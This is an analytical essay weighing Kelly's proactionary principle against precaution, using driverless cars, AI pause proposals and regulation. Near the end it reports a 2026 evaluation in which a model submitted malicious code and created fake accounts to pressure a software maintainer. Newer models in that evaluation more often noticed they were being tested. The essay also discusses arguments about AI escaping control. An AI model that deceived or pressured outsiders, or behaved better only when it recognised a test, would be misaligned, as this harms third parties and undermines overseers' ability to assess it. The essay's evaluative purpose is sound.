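Some harms cannot be corrected in time. In *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their case for precaution on what insurers and probability theorists call ruin, a loss that cannot be recovered, such as a gambler losing everything or a species going extinct. If each exposure carries the same independent chance *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so enough exposures make ruin almost certain, however small *p* is. If *p* is 1%, the chance of surviving 100 exposures is about 37%. With their own example of one in ten thousand, it falls to the same level after about 10,000 exposures.

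They would apply strong precaution only where harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. Elsewhere, they favour ordinary cost-benefit analysis and a good deal of tinkering, since "local failure serves as information for improvement". That is very close to Kelly's view of testing. They answer the common complaint that precaution would stop anyone from crossing the road by pointing out that a pedestrian's fatal mistake does not kill everybody else. Kelly's five proactions, which dropped More's priority for irreversible harms, contain no answer to this argument.

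Deciding which technologies belong in the dangerous class is much harder. Taleb and colleagues leave out small-scale nuclear power, because its accidents are local and well studied, and include genetically modified crops, because their genes can spread and whole populations eat them. Parrott Lab, a plant genetics group at the University of Georgia, objects that their case against the crops ignores biological realities. The formula cannot settle this dispute over whether *p* is effectively zero, because it takes *p* as given.

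Taleb and colleagues treat ruin as an infinite loss, which creates a deeper problem. Any chance of an infinite loss, however small, outweighs every finite benefit. But doing nothing may also carry some chance of ruin, for instance from a pandemic that a forgone technology would have stopped. Both options then have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer either, which is Sunstein's objection again. Taleb and colleagues try to avoid this by treating natural risks as practically zero, since life has survived natural variation for three billion years. That record is some comfort about life on Earth, but less about human civilisation, which is much younger and more fragile.

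Comparing the chances of survival works better. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% chance of ruin every year, and a new technology would halve that risk but carries a one-time 1% chance of ruin when introduced. Over a century, the chance of survival is about 90% without the technology and 94% with it. These numbers are invented, and less favourable ones would reverse the answer. The example shows only that Kelly is right to count the risks of inaction, even when the worst outcome is extinction.

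The formula also assumes that *p* stays fixed. If the risk started at 1% and learning halved it after every exposure, the chance of survival would never fall below about 98%. Some risks also do not recur with each exposure. Joy recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists feared that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and that a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. That figure reflected uncertainty about a physical fact, so once the first bomb had gone off without igniting the atmosphere, a second of the same kind did not add another three in a million.

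Kelly can reply that trials reduce risk by teaching people how a technology behaves. Small failures can reveal a fault before it becomes disastrous, but a run of uneventful trials gives little warning. A technology with a 1% chance of ruin in each trial would usually get through ten trials safely, just as one with no such risk would. The case for trying therefore depends on whether a dangerous technology fails in small, visible ways before it fails disastrously.

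### Why Kelly expected time to correct AI

Kelly thought AI would leave people plenty of time. In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on The Technium, he attacks the idea of the Singularity, a point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that nobody can foresee what follows. He quotes a scenario in which a new superhuman AI within hours works out how artificial proteins fold, emails orders to laboratories, and two days later receives the parts for a tiny machine that builds more advanced ones. Kelly himself predicts that "not much" will happen the day after such an AI appears.

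His reason is that intelligence alone does not produce knowledge of the world, and he calls the belief that it does "thinkism." Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and physicists who were a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but somebody must check them against the real world, and those checks can go no faster than the processes being tested. In the delay model, Kelly expects the need for experiments to keep *T* long, which gives people time to notice mistakes.

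*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to the post, accepts that science needs experiments but argues that a superhuman AI could choose better ones and run them faster and in parallel. It might learn from ten experiments what people would learn from a thousand. This is a fair point about the pace of research, though the AI would still have to wait for the slowest necessary experiment.

Kelly returned to the subject in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), where he rejected five assumptions he saw behind fears of an AI takeover and offered a counterclaim to each.

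| Assumption | Kelly's counterclaim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept |
| We will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like our own | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AI will not be either |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the imitation of human thought in other materials |
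| Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| Exploding superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that superintelligence could exist even if Kelly were right on every point. It need not be human or unlimited, because "it only needs to outperform us". Felten gave the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, so it is meaningful to call them better players. He expected machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another.

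Kelly could answer that nobody has a complete list of the skills that make up intelligence. This hardly matters for safety, because an AI could be dangerous even if it surpassed people only at the skills that let it escape correction, such as writing software, planning and persuasion.

Kelly admits in the same essay that he could be wrong and that the chance of a superhuman AI is above zero. He compares it to an asteroid strike, which deserves some attention but should not govern policy on everything else. The comparison is weak because what engineers build affects the risk from AI but does not make an asteroid strike more likely.

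The evidence from 2026 on both essays is mixed. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard questions, which Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Mathematics doesn't require physical experiments, so an AI can make a great deal of progress in it by thinking alone. Kelly's argument never applied to mathematics, and he was wrong to state it as a general rule about solving problems.

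Kelly's views have held up better in biology. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins. According to UA.News, in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), roughly one design in nine bound to its target, and it took laboratory tests to identify them. The need for tests supports Kelly's view of experiments, but the use of general-purpose models counts against his claim that AI would not be general-purpose, even though specialised models helped.

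The difference between the two cases matters for his whole argument because slow experiments give people time to correct an AI that designs drugs. They protect people much less from an AI that does harm through software, which can act and spread at the speed of a network.

### Kelly's posts of 2026

Kelly has since partly changed his mind about trial and error. In *Without a theory of intelligence*, posted in August 2026, he argues that nobody knows what intelligence is or how to measure it, and that without a theory "we can never predict what AI will do". He calls current work on alignment, the attempt to make AI act on the values its developers intend, "unscientific trial and error". He thinks there is a good chance that real alignment will require a theory.

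In 2010, Kelly thought real-world trial and error was the only reliable way to judge a technology. Now he considers it a poor substitute for understanding, at least where the aim is to give a machine values. But he does not suggest waiting for a theory. He expects researchers to build many AIs in order to understand them, just as engineers improved the steam engine by tinkering for decades before they had a theory of heat. That tinkering was wasteful, but a bad steam engine could not copy itself, as the technologies Joy feared might.

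Others have started from the same ignorance and reached a gloomier conclusion. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had earlier argued, in a column described by the Santa Fe Institute, that we may be ill-equipped for alignment without a better theory of intelligence. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* calls the prospects of aligning smarter-than-human AI "quite dim" without a science of artificial minds. It adds that such a science would probably make AI more powerful well before making it safe, and that parts of the theory would have to work on the first high-stakes attempt. Kelly's own post lends some support to the worry about power. He lists, among the benefits of a theory, knowing before an expensive training run whether the approach is close to the best possible. That knowledge would help a company build a stronger AI even if no one had learned to align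 it.

Kelly's *Swarm Intelligence*, published in October, describes a world fifty years from now in which countless small AIs, most of them unnoticed, depend on one another like the species of a coral reef. He compares managing them to gardening. People would use containment, "many layers of fences", permissions and isolation, and would steer the whole system by observing it and constantly intervening. In 2010 he had written that the worst thing to do with self-replicating technologies was to "banish and isolate them". He has not reversed himself, because isolating one AI is different from banning AI, but he now gives barriers a role they did not have in the five proactions. Taleb and colleagues also recommend barriers, to keep local failures from spreading.

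The swarm would be difficult to correct, however. Kelly expects that no company or government will control it, and that a mistake may have no single author, owner or operator. He admits that people have no practical way to assign responsibility for harm that arises between AIs. His fourth proaction requires somebody to fix the harm quickly and pay for it, but in the swarm there may be nobody responsible. In another post, *Most Improbable Agent of You*, he says he would much prefer a billion AIs running the world to three or four. Having a billion would spread power more widely, which is a good reason to prefer it, but a fault shared by a billion privately owned AIs would be much harder to repair than a fault in four.

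Kelly still doubts the extreme predictions. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, introduced a September conversation with Kelly as an account of why Kelly refuses to believe in either heaven or hell. Kelly has accepted that AI needs fences and that alignment may need a theory nobody has, but in these posts he names no result that would lead him to stop building while people look for that theory.

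## Driverless cars and frontier AI: testing in use or pausing first

Driverless cars suit Kelly's rule much better than self-replicating machines do. A faulty car hurts only the people near it, and the company that runs a fleet can change the software in every car or take the cars off the road. In 2010, when driverless cars were still experimental, Kelly argued against banning them. They now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so his argument can be checked against their record.

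### How many miles it takes to prove a car safe

Kelly holds that nobody can prove a technology safe before people use it. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving such a proof would take for driverless cars.

American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013. Suppose a driverless fleet covers *n* miles without a death. If its true rate were *F* deaths per mile, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *F*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers, testers need enough miles to push that chance down to 5%:

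(1 − *F*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 / *F*

With *F* at 1.09 × 10^−8, *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

That would show only that the cars are no worse than people. If they are really 20% safer, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, over some 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing at the same level of confidence that they are safer at all. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same test for injuries needs only 161 million miles.

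Kelly is therefore right about deaths. If a regulator demanded this proof before release, a car that could save thousands of lives a year would never reach the public. But Kalra and Paddock recommended simulations, pilot studies and "planned adaptive regulation" rather than simply letting companies start selling. Under such regulation, officials schedule safety reviews from the outset and change the requirements as evidence comes in.

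### Waymo's record in 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is almost exactly RAND's minimum, but it does not pass RAND's test, because the minimum assumes no deaths and Waymo's safety page counts deaths together with serious injuries. The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes that hurt someone, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 the company would expect for human drivers. They were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

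These are the company's own figures, but outside research reaches a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. Quartz (2026) reports some reservations: severe crashes are rare, so the counts are small, and much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, adds that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so data from old miles may be of little use for judging the current version. These changes are also a problem for RAND's formula, which assumes a fixed rate.

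How safe Waymo looks also depends heavily on the comparison. Its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is not far below the national figure in the RAND report, 0.77 reported injuries per million miles. Waymo compares itself with a rate of 3.77, because it drives in cities, where crashes are more common, and because people do not report every injury. That benchmark is fairer, but it leaves out freeways, where the trouble in 2026 occurred.

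Waymo began taking passengers on Californian freeways in November 2025. In May 2026, after incidents in construction zones, California restricted the service and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. In June, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars because their software might drive them into closed construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Freeway rides resumed gradually from late July, but the fault recurred. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

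On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that one car had also tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo again stopped freeway rides everywhere. It then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars twice, once for the closed lanes and once because cars did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. At the end of November one of the two faults still had no fix.

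Much of this follows Kelly's proactions. Daily service exposed a fault that Waymo had not eliminated in years of freeway driving, and the company kept trying to correct it. But its first correction failed, and the state had to step in twice. Kelly thinks regulators should not penalise anyone for potential harm, and Waymo says these incidents caused no collisions or injuries. But California was right to act before a construction worker was killed. A defender of Kelly could call the order redirection, since the cars still run on city streets, but the redirection took the form of a prohibition, as it did with DDT.

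The slow correction did little damage partly because the fleet grew slowly. The number of cars rose by less than a fifth between the June and November recalls, which implies a very long doubling time in the delay model.

### California's staged permits

California combines prior approval with testing in use. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to run a commercial service. For ordinary cars, each phase takes at least 50,000 miles. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. After approval, the DMV can still limit the fleet's size, the cars' speed, and the areas and weather they drive in. It can also revoke a permit, as Inside Global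 Tech notes.

Meeting the mileage requirement proves very little about a car's safety. By RAND's formula, 100,000 miles without a death show only that the car kills fewer than about 3,000 people per 100 million miles, a limit about 2,750 times the human rate. The test miles can reveal gross faults, but the state has to rely on the safety case and what happens after release for everything else.

The burden of proof also shifts from the company, which must first meet an achievable standard, to officials, who need grounds to intervene once the cars are in service. After the November order, the burden returned to Waymo, which must show that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond safely. These stages resemble the prototypes and pilot programmes that Kelly recommends, except that officials can refuse permission at each one.

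### The calls to pause AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The signatories asked all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the main developers would not agree to pause. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

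In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explains why he signed. He would probably not have done so a year earlier, but progress had been faster than he expected. Competition after the release of ChatGPT was pushing companies to take less care, and laws take time to pass. He thought companies were accelerating "at the expense of the precautionary principle". He did not expect GPT-4 to become autonomous, and worried more about what people might do with it and its successors.

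The letter puts the burden of proof on developers, who should build powerful systems only once everyone is confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. This is strong precaution, but it applies only to the largest models and, at first, for only six months. Bengio's own reasoning is milder, since he wants to weigh each risk by its size and probability, as More's principle also requires.

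The same institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, goes further. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. They would lift it only with broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. The burden again falls on those who want to build, but this time there is no end date. Evidence of safety might not be enough, since people may refuse a technology that experts consider safe. Kelly, by contrast, wants governments to wait for a consensus about harm before they regulate.

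### Bailey's and Kurzweil's objections

Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, and Ray Kurzweil both objected to the 2023 letter. *The Proactionary Principle* lists them among the keynote participants at the 2004 summit that led to More's principle, so their objections are not an independent endorsement of it.

Bailey (2023) argues in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause'* that the letter's condition amounts to demanding nearly perfect foresight, which people do not have. He thinks people learn by trial and error, and he approves of OpenAI's plan to release weaker systems first so that nobody has only "one shot to get it right". He also doubts that China would join a moratorium. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023), he also lists failed prophecies, including Bertrand Russell's 1963 estimate that the odds were about three to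 one against humanity surviving the century.

The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Russell gave humanity a one in four chance of survival, so humanity's survival hardly refutes him. If humanity had gone extinct, nobody could have compiled the list. Poor foresight is also a reason to doubt confident predictions of safety. Bailey's point about weaker systems is much better, because it offers a way to learn without risking everything, but it depends on weak systems failing in the same ways as strong ones.

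Kurzweil said in 2023 that he had not signed the open letter because "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague to be practical. He also saw a coordination problem, since those who paused might fall far behind those who refused. And he feared that a pause would lose benefits in medicine, education and energy, when more specific measures could deal with the dangers. The vagueness can be fixed with a measurable threshold, such as the European Union's AI Act's use of the amount of computation in a model's training. The coordination problem is harder to solve. Bengio accepts that the hope of slowing the companies is slim, but he suspects that many people inside them would welcome rules that also bound their competitors. Such rules might work within one country, but rivals such as the United States and China would need a treaty with inspections.

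California's freeway order avoided most of these difficulties. It applied to one company, the state could enforce it, and the company knew what it had to demonstrate. Those who want to pause AI have yet to define a comparable test for ending the pause.

### Kelly on steering technology in 2023

Kelly's fullest recent account of regulation is in the Noahpinion interview *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist*. He describes three ways to steer a technology. Users steer it by choosing what to use, mute or ignore. Governments steer it by regulation, which he says can work and "is often necessary". Inventors and companies steer it by solving the problems that earlier inventions created.

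Kelly objects that people call for rules at the first news of possible harm, when their impressions of the technology are almost certainly wrong, so early rules tend to slow it more than guide it. He therefore wants "more than precautionary type of evidence" before governments regulate. His example of success is DDT, which he says regulators moved from plantations to villages. In 2010 he had used it to show the harm that bans do.

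Kelly expected steering AI to be even messier than steering social media, and he expected agreement on a direction to come very slowly. He said that "slow should be mandatory regulation", which could mean that regulators should move slowly or that they should make developers move slowly. The interview does not mention the pause letter, so it is not evidence of his view of the letter. He was also more confident about alignment then than in his August 2026 post, saying that it was not difficult to program ethical guidelines into an AI because "it is just more code".

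### Who must prove what under current measures

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) covers all three, including the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Europe already has binding rules, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The White House has a voluntary accord, signed in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

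| Measure | Who must produce the evidence | Nearest principle |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act: approval before release | The developer | Strong precaution, if the standard is high |
| SAFE AI Act: liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Mainly the injured party, after the harm | Rapid correction of harm |
| EU AI Act: evaluation, market restrictions and fines | Mainly the Commission | Continual assessment, backed by prohibition |
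| White House accord: internal teams and outside auditors | The companies and the auditors they hire | Continual assessment |

Requiring prior approval is not always a strong form of precaution. California requires driverless cars to be approved in advance but does not demand impossible proof of safety, and a regulator under the MONITOR Act could do the same.

Liability is closest to what More and Kelly wanted. More's first version praises the common law for holding people liable in proportion to foreseeable risk, and Kelly's blog post centres on restitution. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without anyone having to predict the harm. But a company can pay only what it owns, so liability does little to deter it from risking a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over. The SAFE AI draft also includes more precautionary measures. It would put government evaluators inside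 AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, which would give people more time to find and correct faults.

The accord requires the least of companies. Auditors can find problems a company has missed, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor has some influence over how hard the auditor looks.

### A test that reached outsiders

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute reported that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

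This is awkward for Kelly because even a small trial run by specialists affected somebody who had nothing to do with it. It is also awkward for those who would rely on approval before release, since the danger arose during the kind of testing that approval might require. Stronger isolation would have protected the maintainer, but a rule about release alone would not have.

The test also showed something that would have been hard to learn by argument. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. The model could recognise the harm and still go ahead, so questioning a model is a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

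Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, as Kelly would hope, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. They may have improved, or they may behave better when they recognise a test, and the lower attack rate alone does not show which. Continual assessment is much less reliable if a system can tell when it is being assessed. Crash investigators do not have this problem, because cars do not detect inspections and drive more carefully in response.

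### Resilience and the case for stopping first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend a position close to Kelly's in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI's methods may improve quickly but organisations will adopt them slowly, especially where mistakes could do serious harm, so the largest effects will take decades. They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They therefore recommend making society resilient, so that it can absorb shocks and recover from them whichever forecast turns out to be right. Governments could require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and strengthen defences against cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose confining powerful models to a few developers, because these limits are hard to enforce and leave society exposed if they fail.

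This improves on the five proactions because it prepares for late correction instead of assuming somebody will manage it. But slow adoption gives less protection than they suggest. A hospital may take years to trust an AI with its patients, but Claude Mythos 5 needed only an internet connection to reach a stranger's software project.

The strongest reply comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to overpower them. Its good behaviour matters most once it is strong enough to do so, and if it fails then, nobody will be left to recover from the mistake or learn from it.

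Their argument holds only if an AI could become powerful enough to defeat every defence, and if its behaviour in earlier tests would be a poor guide to what it did next. The July test provides no evidence about the first condition, which Narayanan and Kapoor have reasons to doubt. It gives some support to the second, because a model that recognises tests may behave differently outside them. The institute could learn this only because somebody had built the model, which is a point in favour of building. But researchers are still far from understanding the models they already have, and they could go on studying those during a pause in training stronger ones.
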